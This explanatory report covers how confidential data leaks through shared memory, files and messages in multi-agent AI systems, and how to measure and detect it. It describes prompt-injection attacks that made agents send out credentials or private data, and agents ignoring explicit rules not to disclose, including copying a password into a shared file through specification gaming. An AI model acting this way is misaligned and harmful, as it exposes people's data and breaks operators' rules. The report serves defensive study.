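# Data exfiltration through shared memory and artifacts in multi-agent AI systems, and how to detect it

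## What do agents share, and when is a flow of data unauthorised?

Data exfiltration is the transfer of data out of a computer system without permission. In a system built from several AI agents, one agent can write confidential data to a file, memory entry or ticket, and another can later read it and send it to an outside service. This can happen even when each agent uses only the permissions its operator gave it. Computer scientists have studied how information flows through ordinary software since the 1970s. In these agent systems, by contrast, a language model decides at each step what to pass on and how to word it.

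### Agents, tools and context windows

An agent is a language model that has tools and chooses its own next actions. A tool is a function that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as a web search, a database query or a command that sends an email. The model writes the call, the software runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the job ends. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools for "discretionary actions". Because of this discretion, an agent can copy a field from one place to another without a programmer having written that step, which a conventional program would need.

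The model can only take into account what is in its context window, the text it reads before producing its next output. The window is limited in size and holds the operator's instructions, the user's request, the results of tool calls and the record of earlier steps.

In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one job. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an ordinary example, which answers questions that need a lot of searching. A lead agent draws up a plan and saves it to a memory outside its context window, because the software cuts the window off past 200,000 tokens (word fragments). It then starts several subagents, each with its own window and its own part of the question. They search in parallel and return condensed findings, and the lead agent decides whether it needs more. Finally, a separate citation agent matches the claims in the report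 to their sources. On Anthropic's internal test, this arrangement outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. That is the company's figure for its own product, using 2025 models, but it may help explain why operators accept the extra complexity.

Because the windows are separate, an agent sees what another has read only if something carries it across, such as a direct message or a shared store, which is anything that one agent can write and another can read. This movement of data from one agent to another is a cross-agent flow. Products differ in which route they use. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, subagents return a result to the agent that called them, while members of an "agent team" coordinate through a shared task list and message each other directly. People often take part too. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes staff working in the same threads as agents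 that triage feedback, write code, review changes and report status.

### The kinds of shared store

Agents share data mostly through five kinds of store. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, which an operator can tighten or loosen.

| Shared store | Who can usually write | Who can usually read | How long the content lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector or key-value memory | Any agent connected to the memory service | Any connected agent, unless the operator sets narrower scopes | Across sessions, until someone deletes or replaces the entry |
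| Workspace files | Agents and people with access to the folder | The same agents and people, and programs they run there | Until deletion, often well past the end of the task |
| Tickets and database rows | Agents and staff; outsiders too, where customers can open tickets | Anyone whose role covers the tracker or table | Often months or years |
| Message boards | Every agent in the team | Every agent in the team | The length of the run, or longer if the software saves the board |
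| Shared context | Every participant in the thread, and every tool whose output lands in it | Every participant | Until the run ends or the window overflows, though logs may keep a copy |

A key-value memory returns the entry saved under a given name. A vector memory stores each passage as a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the passages closest in meaning to a query. An agent can therefore receive a confidential entry it did not know existed, because the entry is close in meaning to its query.

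The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a move from isolated local memories, with agents passing messages between them, to central vector stores, blackboards and documents open to every agent. The change reduced duplicated work and helped teams of agents coordinate over long tasks. According to the survey, it also left them without access control that takes an agent's role or permissions into account.

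*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reviews popular frameworks and finds that they share data broadly. In AutoGPT, any step of a run can read any data in memory. In MetaGPT, every agent in the workflow sees the messages that each role posts. CrewAI's messages between agents carry the full context of the task, and LangChain has no default mechanism for restricting access to memory. Operators can add controls, so these findings mostly describe the frameworks' default settings, which many operators probably leave unchanged.

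Memory services with finer controls have begun to appear. *AIM* (2026) describes a design that separates private memories from shared ones and enforces the separation in the retrieval index, so that a search on behalf of one user cannot return another user's private entries. This protects only entries the system has classified as private, and *AIM* notes that no existing benchmark tests the classification. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers MemClaw, a memory service already in production, which attaches to each memory a scope (who may read it), a provenance (where it came from) and rules for how it may move between agents. Tests through the live interface still found a flaw, since fixed, in the scope check when a caller fetched a memory by its identifier.

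El Yagoubi and colleagues point out that agent memory can outlive a run and carry data from one session into another. Files can do the same. According to the developer blog alexop.dev, the task files of a Claude Code team stay on disk until a clean-up command removes them. The blog also describes such teams as having "no shared memory". That is true of memory in the narrow sense, but the task files are still a shared store, and an operator who looks only for components with "memory" in the name will miss stores like this.

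### Sources, sinks and egress

Security engineers analyse flows by asking where data enters and where it can do damage. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies this approach to agents. In its analysis, an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

Exfiltration involves two kinds of source that agents read from. A sensitive source holds data that must not leave the system, such as a payroll table or a patient record. An untrusted source holds text that an outsider may have written. Lecture slides from UT Austin list emails, webpages, pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) and third-party software packages as examples. An inbox is both sensitive and untrusted, because it holds private correspondence and anyone with the address can add to it.

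A sink is an action with an outside or security-relevant effect, such as running a system command or changing a cloud account. Egress is sending data out of the system, and an egress call is a sink that does this. Some egress calls look like reading. For example, when an agent opens a web address, it sends a request to whoever runs that site, and the request can carry data. OpenAI therefore applies its safeguard against leaks to links and searches as well as to messages.

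A shared store can become a sensitive or an untrusted source depending on what agents put in it. Once an agent copies salaries into a ticket, the ticket is a sensitive source for every later reader. Pasting in text from a webpage makes it an untrusted source too, even though the operator may still think of it as internal. One way to track these changes is with labels, which record how confidential or trustworthy a piece of data is.

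### One fact, different recipients

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) argues that whether data is sensitive and whether a flow of that data is authorised are separate questions. Suppose a user gives a protected value, such as a diagnosis, to agent A, which is authorised to receive it, and A forwards it to agent B, which is not. The value is equally sensitive at both steps, but only the forwarding violates the policy, and it can happen without an attacker or a compromised agent.

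They write the policy as a function. It takes the protected attribute, the type of value, the channel, the recipient, and whether that recipient belonged to the original task or joined because of how the designers laid out the team. It returns ALLOW, or SANITIZE if the system must alter the value before passing it on. An authorised recipient who sees the value commits no violation. Data leaks only when an unauthorised recipient can recover the value. If that recipient gets an altered version from which it cannot recover the original, the data has crossed a boundary but has not leaked. In their tests, a filter that redacted every sensitive value it detected, whoever the recipient was, preserved only 20.5% of the disclosures that the policy allowed.

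This idea predates language-model agents. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced it as contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), arguing that information must be gathered and shared in ways that suit its context and follow that context's norms of distribution. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she sets out five parameters that a complete norm must specify; omitting any of them makes the description ambiguous. They are the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information flows, such as consent, confidentiality, legal compulsion or sale).

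Suppose a clinic uses three agents: a records agent that reads patient files, a referral agent that writes to specialists, and a booking agent that arranges appointments through an outside calendar service. The clinic sends a patient's epilepsy diagnosis to a neurologist in a referral letter. The sender is the clinic, the recipient is the neurologist, the subject is the patient, the type of information is a diagnosis, and the terms are medical confidentiality. This flow is appropriate. Now suppose the records agent also writes the diagnosis into a shared task note, and the booking agent copies the note into the calendar entry. The sender, subject and type of information are the same, but the recipient is now a calendar company that has no duty of medical confidentiality, so the flow is inappropriate. If the patient had asked the clinic to put the condition in the entry so that a relative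 who shares the calendar would know, the terms would be different and the flow could be appropriate.

Nissenbaum's theory concerns personal information, so a password or an unreleased product plan has no subject in her sense. The other four parameters carry over without much trouble. She also reports a proposal by the computer scientist Anupam Datta to add the use of the information as a parameter, and says she is increasingly persuaded by it. The addition seems right for agents, because a support agent may read a customer's address to ship a parcel but not to draft an advertisement.

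*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls implementing contextual integrity in software a "distant ideal", because attempts tend to fix in place norms taken from legal codes, surveys or the researchers' own judgment, whereas social norms change and are hard to define. *Say Something Else* (2026) cites evidence that people often disagree about what counts as a privacy violation, and concludes that fixed filtering rules cannot be enough for agents. A detector still needs something definite to check against, which in practice is a policy written by the operator. In this working sense, a flow is unauthorised when the policy does not permit it for that data, recipient and purpose. If the policy is badly written, a flow can comply with it and still be one that the person the data describes would rightly object to.

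Researchers also differ in how strictly they define a leak, which affects any count of leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues, who sort the pathways in an agent system into seven channels, start from a "vault" of sensitive fields and mark some of them as necessary for the task. Any other vault field that appears in a channel counts as a leak, even between agents of the same organisation. They present this as an application of contextual integrity, but it is a rule of data minimisation, and Nissenbaum explicitly declines to equate privacy with minimisation. The strict rule still makes sense for engineering, because privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require organisations to limit internal sharing, and internal messages end up in logs that an intruder might reach. However, a count of its breaches measures exposure to risk, and El Yagoubi and colleagues themselves treat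 leakage as a proxy for potential harm.

### Three causes

A common cause is careless sharing, where an agent passes on more than the next agent needs without having been tricked into it. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe healthcare workflows in which a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. They attribute such leaks to misconfiguration, framework defaults and overly helpful models. Careless sharing can also expose one user's data to another. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which this happened through benign interactions alone.

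Security researchers discuss injected text more than any other cause. Prompt injection is text placed in content that an agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the text as coming from a third party, someone other than the user or the AI. The attack can work because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's words in one context window, as the same kind of tokens, and nothing in the tokens themselves distinguishes an instruction from quoted text. Early attacks were often blunt commands, but OpenAI now finds that the most effective ones resemble social engineering, the way con artists manipulate people. It gives the example of a 2025 attack on ChatGPT through an email that read like routine office correspondence, which worked in 50% of trials with one particular user request. OpenAI also says that most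 attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. An attacker needs much less access to write a webpage that an agent might visit than to control one of the agent's tools.

An agent can also act outside its instructions with no outsider involved. NIST lists this separately from injected text and planted backdoors. It notes that an uncompromised model may still threaten confidentiality, for instance through specification gaming, where the model satisfies the letter of a goal in a way that its designers did not intend. An agent told to get a piece of software running might copy a password into a shared file so that another agent can finish the job, despite having been shown a rule against it. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite a benchmark, MAGPIE, in which agents in negotiations leaked information at rates of up to 56% despite explicit instructions not to disclose it. It will not always be clear from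 the transcript of a run whether an agent pursued its goal at the expense of the rule or carelessly failed to apply the rule, and the MAGPIE leaks may include both.

For an operator, the cause of a leak mostly affects the remedy. Narrower sharing deals with carelessness, and keeping outsiders' text away from agents with access to secrets helps against injection. If an agent disregards its instructions, adding more is unlikely to help much, and the operator needs a control the agent cannot override. A detector that searches for malicious text will miss a careless leak, which contains none. The causes can also combine in one leak. For example, the clinic's records agent carelessly leaves a diagnosis in a task note on Monday, and on Thursday another agent, following instructions hidden in an email, finds the note and sends it out.

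## How can data leave through an agent that was never given access to it?

An agent that is allowed to read the data can copy it into a shared store, where another agent without access to the original can read the copy and send it out. Suppose a software company uses two agents to handle service outages. A records agent queries the customer database to find which accounts an outage affects, and it has no network access. A publishing agent has network access so that it can post updates to a status page hosted by an outside firm, but it isn't allowed to read the customer database. Both agents can read and write a workspace file called notes.txt, where they leave findings for each other.

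During an outage, the records agent reads the database and writes in notes.txt that a failed server has cut off forty accounts. It adds the customers' names and email addresses in case they are useful. The publishing agent opens notes.txt to find out what went wrong, then posts an update with the notes attached, which puts the customer details on another firm's server.

| Step | Agent | Action | Permission that covers it |
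|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Records agent | Queries the customer database | May read customer data |
| Write | Records agent | Saves its findings in notes.txt | May write to the workspace |
| Read | Publishing agent | Opens notes.txt | May read the workspace |
| Send | Publishing agent | Posts the update and the notes | May use the network |

Every step passes because each permission check tests only whether the operator allows one agent to perform one action on one object. The publishing agent never breaks the rule against opening the database. The operator presumably meant that rule to keep customer data away from the agent, but the check on opening notes.txt doesn't cover where the file's contents came from.

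The company has also followed standard security advice by giving both agents least privilege. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines this as giving a component only the permissions its task requires. The paper treats secure information flow as a separate principle. A sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, controls only whether an agent gets the information in the first place.

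In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) describe almost the same sequence among coding agents, in which one agent reads a secret and writes it to disk, and another sends it out. They class this as an old operating-system problem that agents speed up, and propose a provenance ledger for the workspace that would block the second agent from sending the secret.

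### Colluding smartphone apps

This problem appeared on smartphones around 2011. Android ran each app in its own sandbox, and users approved an app's permissions when they installed it. *Wild Android collusions* (Blasco, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes Soundcomber, a demonstration malware, as the first documented case of apps colluding. One app had permission to use the microphone and picked out the digits the user pressed during calls to telephone banks. It passed them to a partner app, which had permission to use the internet and sent them to a remote server.

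In *Application Collusion Attack on the Permission-Based Security Model*, Marforio, Francillon and Capkun (2011) built a pair of apps much like the records agent and the publishing agent. Only the contacts manager could read the address book, and only the weather app could use the network. A careful user might refuse a single app that asked for both permissions but install these two. Marforio and colleagues traced the attack, which exploited no software bug, to the assumption that apps restricted individually are safe to combine.

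That assumption fails for agents too, and the general lesson is a composition principle: parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together.

There is less evidence that real apps have colluded to steal data than that they could. Marforio and colleagues looked for collusion among apps on the Android market and found none. Blasco and colleagues later searched more than 50,000 apps and found collusion in 20 that contained the same software library, MoPlus SDK. Those apps used shared files to work out which of them had the most permissions, so that the library could run its back door there. The shared files helped coordinate an attack but did not carry stolen data between apps. Benton's *When Apps Secretly Team Up to Steal Your Data* (2017) summarises a study that found more than 20,000 pairs of apps that leak data, but these pairs are not necessarily malicious. As Blasco and colleagues point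 out, a careless developer can expose data by accident, and this leaves the same traces on the phone as deliberate collusion.

With apps, a programmer has to write the code that puts the data into the channel, whether on purpose or by mistake. An agent with write access to a file can copy anything it has read into that file, so data can leak between agents without a plan or a programming error.

### Paths from a source to a sink

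An operator can look for such routes in advance by drawing the system as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The points are the sources, agents, stores and sinks. Each arrow runs in a direction that data can move: from a source to an agent that can read it, from an agent to a store it can write, from a store to an agent that can read it, or from an agent to a sink it can call. A leak is possible when a path runs from a sensitive source to an outside sink. In the outage example, the path is:

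customer database → records agent → notes.txt → publishing agent → status page host

A permission check covers one arrow at a time, and the operator has good reasons for allowing each of these.

The graph also makes the composition principle exact. On its own, the records agent has a path from the database to notes.txt, and the publishing agent has a path from notes.txt to the outside. Joining them at notes.txt creates a complete path from the database to the outside. Combining parts does not always create a complete path. If the records agent could read notes.txt but not write to it, no customer data could reach the publishing agent through that file.

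Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, apply the same principle to the protocols that connect agents with tools and with each other. They built five formal models in which protocols share infrastructure, and found 20 violations of the requirement that security properties still hold when protocols are combined. In one pattern, text injected through a tool protocol caused delegation between agents to exceed its original scope. Because these violations were found in models, some may not be exploitable in a running product.

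For phones, Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming*, turned the search for paths into a program. Its rule for information theft, slightly simplified, is:

sensitive_info(A) ∧ information_outside(B) ∧ communicate(A, B) → information_collusion(A, B)

Apps A and B could steal information together if A can access sensitive data, B can send data off the phone, and A can send to B over a channel that B receives on. On eleven apps that the researchers wrote for the test, the program found every colluding group, but it also flagged eight cases in which apps were merely cooperating. A path therefore means only that a leak is possible, and an operator needs other evidence to tell whether one has happened.

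Agent systems will probably produce more of these harmless matches. Blasco and colleagues left Android's shared storage out of their large-scale search because up to 40% of the apps in their large collection could read and write it, and their program could not tell which files each app used there. Treating all of those apps as connected would have swamped the results. A common workspace for agents works much like that storage, but an operator cannot leave it out because most of the sharing happens there.

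### Counting the pairs

A simple way to compare layouts is to count source-to-egress pairs, in which one agent can read sensitive data and another, reachable from it, can send data out. For example, a team of six agents might have two readers that can read sensitive data, three senders that can make egress calls, and a planner that can do neither. If all six share one workspace, each reader can pass data to each sender, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.

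Splitting the workspace removes the pairs whose reader and sender end up in different workspaces. If workspace *i* has *r*ᵢ readers and *e*ᵢ senders, and nothing connects the workspaces, the total number of pairs is the sum of *r*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ, which depends on how the agents are divided among the workspaces.

| Layout | Source-to-egress pairs |
|---|---|
| One workspace for all six agents | 2 × 3 = 6 |
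| Half A has one reader and one sender; half B has one reader and two senders | (1 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 3 |
| The same halves, and the planning agent can read and write both | 6 |
| The same halves, and the planning agent can read both but write only to B | 5 |
| Both readers in one half and all three senders in the other | (2 × 0) + (0 × 3) = 0 |

The planning agent restores the missing paths by carrying material between the halves. An auditor checking for dangerous permissions would probably rate it the safest of the six agents, because it can't open sensitive sources or contact the outside world. Limiting its writes to half B helps only a little, because data from A can still reach the two senders in B. A staff member or backup program that copies files between the halves would have the same effect.

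The layout with no pairs is safest, but it also stops the readers from passing anything to the senders, including the cause of the outage, which the publishing agent needs. Most teams will want some connection between the two groups and will have to decide what may pass through it.

The count grows quickly because it multiplies sources by sinks. Marforio and colleagues classified a sample of 9,127 Android apps by their permissions and found 223 possible sources and 2,786 possible sinks, or 621,278 pairs. They found no actual collusion, so the number is best read as a measure of exposure. The count also treats two agents that share one rarely used file the same as two that exchange notes all day. An agent that can both read sensitive data and make egress calls needs no partner, so an operator has to list such agents separately.

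### Delays, chains and public stores

The publishing agent may open notes.txt weeks after the records agent wrote to it. By then the records agent may have finished its job and the operator may have withdrawn its access to the database, but neither removes the copy. Marforio and colleagues demonstrated a delayed transfer on Windows Phone 7, where third-party apps could run only while they were on the screen, so two never ran at once. One app left data in the phone's shared picture library, and the other collected the data when the user next opened that app. *PRISM* (2026) describes a similar risk for software-engineering agents. A debugging agent might read a key from a production configuration file into the shared context, and the key can then spread to other agents and reappear later in the work.

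Timing can also rule out paths, because the write has to come before the read. The plain graph ignores timing, as did the rules for detecting app collusion in Asăvoae, Blasco and colleagues (2016), *Towards Automated Android App Collusion Detection*. This matters little for a ticket system that keeps its contents for years. But if the operator wipes the workspace after every task, the graph will show impossible paths between tasks.

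A path can also run through several agents. One of the test groups that Asăvoae and colleagues wrote had three apps: one read the address book, one passed the contacts on through shared storage, and one sent them to the internet. The second app had permission only to write to shared storage. In their large-scale search, Blasco and colleagues looked only at groups of two and three, because an attacker is unlikely to get a user to install more than three apps and larger groups are made up of smaller ones. Listing every group that might collude becomes unmanageable as the number of apps rises, but an operator who only wants to know whether a path exists can run an ordinary graph search, which starts at the sensitive source and marks everything that data could reach, however many agents lie in between.

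Some links in a chain carry instructions instead of the secret. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), on agents in supercomputing centres, describes a disclosure in which one agent writes an artifact, another reads protected data, and a third sends context to a model service that the centre has approved. A compromised artifact can steer an agent that has different access from the agent that wrote it. The arrows into and out of the records agent in the graph therefore both matter, because what the agent reads can affect what it later writes.

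Data can leak without a second agent if outsiders can read the store directly. Suppose the company's workspace folder also feeds a public website. The records agent then discloses the customer details as soon as it saves notes.txt, even though its permissions list no network access. In the graph, such a store is an outside sink. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a connector for GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. Through the connector, an agent could read both private code repositories and public issue reports, which an attacker might have filed, and could create pull requests that exposed the private material.

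Data can leak even when it stays in a store internal to the company, because some people who can read the store may not be allowed by policy to see that data. *APEX-Harm* (2026) tests agents on investment banking, law and management consulting tasks in workspaces that several people share. The attacker is a participant who can change some of the content but has no right to certain client information, and tries to get the agent to reveal it while doing its work.

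### The lethal trifecta, spread over several agents

Careless copying alone can send data down any of these paths, but an attacker can use them too. Willison's rule of thumb is that a single agent is vulnerable to such an attack when it has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An outsider can then use prompt injection to make the agent fetch the private data and send it out. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three together.

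Dividing the three capabilities among several agents may not satisfy that advice if the agents share a file, because the team can still have the full trifecta even though the operator gave each agent only one part. Suppose the outage team gains a support agent that can read incoming email but not send any, and that can write to notes.txt. The support agent handles untrusted content, the records agent has private data, and the publishing agent can communicate externally. Text from an email can reach the records agent through notes.txt. The records agent may follow instructions in that text and write customer data to the same file, and the publishing agent may then send that data out.

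Hegelich and colleagues explicitly extend the trifecta to agents that share workspace files, but their version replaces untrusted content with the ability to run system commands. In a demonstration on Google's Antigravity coding tool, which Willison (2025) also reports, a doctored webpage got the main agent to collect credentials and send them out through a browser subagent.

In the graph, Willison's trifecta corresponds to two paths: one carries data from a sensitive source to an outside sink, and the other carries instructions from an untrusted source to an agent that can divert data. The number of agents an attacker has to influence depends on what the agents routinely do. If the records agent always puts customer details in its notes, the attacker only needs to influence the publishing agent. If the publishing agent always posts the notes in full, the attacker only needs to influence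 the records agent.

The trifecta is therefore a test for attacks by outsiders, and a team of agents can leak data without meeting its conditions. The original outage example had no untrusted content, so keeping outsiders' text away from the team would not have prevented that leak. Cutting the data path protects against both prompt injection and accidental leaks.

### The confused deputy

Hegelich and colleagues compare an agent that follows planted instructions to a "confused deputy", an idea from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's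 billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user who had none for the billing file could not direct output to it.

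The publishing agent resembles the compiler when it follows planted instructions in notes.txt to send data somewhere. The operator gave it network access for status updates, but whoever wrote the instructions can use that access for something else. The records agent is in the same position if it follows planted instructions to look up a particular customer.

The analogy does not fit the careless leak, because nobody borrows the publishing agent's authority. The agent posts to the status page on the operator's behalf, and the operator gave it network access for that purpose. Hardy's story also differs in that data is lost but not disclosed to anyone. Capabilities alone would not close the path through notes.txt. The operator could give the records agent capabilities for the database and notes.txt, and the publishing agent capabilities for notes.txt and the status page, and all four steps would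 still work. A capability determines which file or service an agent may use, but not which data the agent may move through it.

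## How much sensitive data reaches shared channels when nobody attacks?

Finding a path from a sensitive source to an outside sink shows that a leak is possible, but not how often agents put sensitive data on that path. To measure this, El Yagoubi and colleagues ran teams of two agents through 1,000 invented office tasks and recorded where confidential details turned up. In the runs with no attack, the agents put confidential details the task didn't need into their messages to each other 69.3% of the time, and into the final answer 26.6% of the time.

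### AgentLeak's seven channels

The tasks in AgentLeak are split equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In one task, the agents schedule a patient's follow-up appointment and check insurance with the billing department. Each task has a vault of sensitive fields, typically 29, of which it needs about three. Two domain experts rated every field, and a field counts as necessary only if both thought the task at least probably required it. Half of the tasks include no attack.

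One agent coordinates and the other does the work. A single agent also attempts the same task for comparison. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested five models: Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. They kept 4,979 runs after excluding 21 that failed. The models were already ageing when the tests ran, between October 2025 and January 2026, so the rates may not hold for current models.

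| Channel | What it carries | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The answer to the user | 26.6% without an attack |
| Messages between agents | Delegated work and replies | 69.3% without an attack |
| Tool inputs | What an agent sends to a tool or outside service | 62% to 86%, depending on the model (small sample) |
| Tool outputs | What the tool returns | Demonstration only |
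| Shared memory | What agents save for later steps or sessions | 46.4% without an attack |
| Logs | Records of the run, including the agents' reasoning | Higher than for tool inputs (small sample) |
| Artifacts | Files and stored records | Demonstration only |

The small sample covered 100 tasks per model and probably included attacks. An earlier version of the AgentLeak paper called the benchmark "full-stack" and gave the same headline rates, but the current version states that the large-scale test covers only the final output, messages and shared memory.

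Attacks made little difference to how often these three channels leaked. Across all runs, with and without attacks, the leak rates were 27.2% for final output, 68.8% for messages and 46.7% for memory. This suggests that most of the leaks came from agents sharing more data than they needed to.

The exact rate is less certain. In a smaller test without attacks on four popular frameworks, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked through messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the absence of attacks, but this can't be right, because the main test's rate was just as high when attacks were excluded. The choice of tasks or the set-up may explain the difference. In a third set of attack-free tasks, which they chose to stress-test defences, the order reversed, and final outputs leaked more often (48%) than internal channels (31%).

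Leak rates also varied widely by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of final outputs and 28.1% of messages, while Mistral Large leaked in 47.5% and 96.2%. GPT-4o had the widest gap in percentage points, at 17.2% and 76.8%, so checking only its final outputs would have greatly understated how often it leaked.

### What an output-only audit misses

Two agents leaked sensitive data in the final output less often than a single agent did (27.2% versus 43.2%), although this may partly reflect the more structured instructions that the pair received. But the pair could also leak data through messages and memory, and 68.9% of its runs leaked somewhere.

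In 2,076 runs, or 41.7% of the total, the final output was clean but the messages or memory contained a leak. An audit of the output alone would have missed about 60% of the roughly 3,430 runs that leaked anywhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues say such an audit misses 41.7% of violations, but that percentage is a share of all runs, including those with no leak. Hidden leaks were most common in healthcare, at 62.4% of all runs, and least common in corporate tasks, at 24.6%.

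Every run that leaked through memory also leaked through a message or the final output, so an auditor who read the messages and final outputs would have found every leaking run without opening the memory. Memory is still worth checking separately, because an entry can outlast the run and reach agents that never saw the original message.

### What counts as a leak

El Yagoubi and colleagues searched each channel for exact copies of canaries, then for recognisable formats such as card numbers, and finally had a language model judge whether the text paraphrased a vault field. For example, a message saying that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" reveals the diagnosis even if the agent leaves out the medical code.

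In a calibration on 1,000 labelled pieces of text, canaries alone caught 8% of leaks, canaries plus formats caught 18%, and adding the judge raised this to 93.4%. The three methods together also wrongly flagged 4.8% of the clean pieces. An expert reviewed 100 of the leaks they found in the main test and agreed that 94 were leaks, so false alarms probably don't account for such high rates. The calibration covered only English text.

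These rates count runs in which at least one unneeded field appeared, not how much data leaked. A message containing one phone number counts the same as one containing a full medical history. A typical vault has about 26 unneeded fields, so an agent that forwards the whole record is certain to leak. Much of the data in the vaults is synthetic, and agents might treat real customer records differently.

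Data in a message or in shared memory has not yet left the system, so these rates mainly measure exposure rather than breaches. Tool inputs are closer to leaving it, since some go straight to an outside service.

### Who receives the data in larger teams

AgentLeak always used the same pair of agents, so it could not show how leaks change as a team grows. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 of its tasks with six arrangements of agents, using the model Qwen3-32B and the framework LangGraph. They counted how often a protected value reached an agent that had no part in the original task.

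| Arrangement | Agents | Runs in which a value reached an added agent, without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 2 | 0%, because there are no added agents |
| One coordinator and six workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| Every agent can message every other | 4 | 45.6% |
| Every agent can message every other | 7 | 44.1% |
| Every agent can message every other | 10 | 44.7% |
| A head, two deputies and four workers | 7 | 49.9% |

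The share of tasks with an unauthorised disclosure in any channel stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. The arrangement mainly affected who received the data. The number of agents mattered less than how they were connected, since teams of four, seven and ten with the same connections gave almost the same result.

These figures depend on the test's policy, which gives the added agents no permission to see any protected value, so every value that reaches one is a violation. In a real team, some of the added agents would need some of the data. The test therefore shows how far values spread when a team grows, but not how often the spread would be improper in practice. Ogundoyin and Ikram contrast their approach with MAMA, a benchmark that also varies how agents are arranged but has an attacker probe their memories.

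Data spread with every model tested, but at very different rates. In the larger teams, GPT-5-mini passed values to added agents in 57% to 66% of runs, and Gemini-3.7-Flash did so in 9% to 12%. Gemini rarely forwarded structured details such as phone numbers or account numbers, but it passed on internal notes in 36.4% of cases and criminal histories in 63.6%. A model with a low average rate can therefore still have a high rate for the data an operator cares about most.

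The framework affects how far a value spreads. AutoGen agents pass messages to each other, so a value reaches a distant agent only if every agent on the way repeats it. In the seven-agent hierarchy, a value reached an added agent in 34.0% of AutoGen runs where an added agent was directly connected to the first agent to read the value, but in only 2.8% of runs where every added agent was at least two steps away. In LangGraph, the rate did not drop with distance (55.9% and 60.3%). Ogundoyin and Ikram think this is because LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read directly, although other differences between the frameworks may contribute. If they are right, distance between agents gives much less protection when the agents share a store.

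They also compared eight frameworks on the same tasks with the same model. Leak rates ran from 0.3% with Google's Agent Development Kit to 43.4% with AutoGen. A low rate does not necessarily mean the agents withheld sensitive data. With LlamaIndex, where the rate was 0.5%, agents reproduced checkable values such as account numbers correctly only 36% of the time.

### A sanitiser that checks the recipient

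A sanitiser is a program that removes or disguises sensitive values before they move on. Ogundoyin and Ikram built one called RECONS, which examines each message, tool call or memory operation in three steps:

1. It looks for sensitive values, using patterns, a small model that recognises names and similar items, and a language-model judge for information that an agent has put in its own words.
2. It looks up whether the policy allows this recipient to have the value. If so, the value passes through unchanged.
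3. If not, it alters the value according to its type. It encrypts an account number into another string of the same format, which someone with the key can reverse, and replaces a name with a consistent pseudonym. It has a model rewrite sensitive prose, and deletes the passage if three attempts fail a check.

RECONS can identify the recipient only when an agent sends a message or reads from memory. When an agent writes to memory, creates a file or calls a tool, nobody yet knows which agent will read the result, so RECONS instead uses a list of fields that the task permits. Any check on the recipient of an entry in a shared store therefore has to happen when an agent reads it.

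The main test covered 405 tasks not used to develop RECONS. Without a sanitiser, recipients could read 96.7% of the values that the policy barred them from seeing. The table compares RECONS with three alternatives, including Presidio, a widely available tool that finds and removes personal data.

| Sanitiser | Forbidden values still readable | Permitted values preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
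| Redact every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted fields | 29.8% | 100% |
| RECONS with the recipient check | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS removed about as much as redacting everything while preserving far more of what the policy allowed. But the version with a fixed list of permitted fields blocked nearly as many forbidden values and preserved all of the permitted ones, so most of the gain over redaction came from having the list. The recipient check added little in this test. The comparison uses only 303 permitted values from ten tasks. The paper also reports that no permitted values were available without a sanitiser, which is hard to reconcile with its definition of the measure.

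Nearly all of the remaining leaks, 9,657 of 10,116, were values that RECONS never detected, so better rules about recipients would not have prevented them. RECONS did worst on information that is sensitive because of its meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy. It left 55.7% of those values readable, compared with 17.6% of names and addresses.

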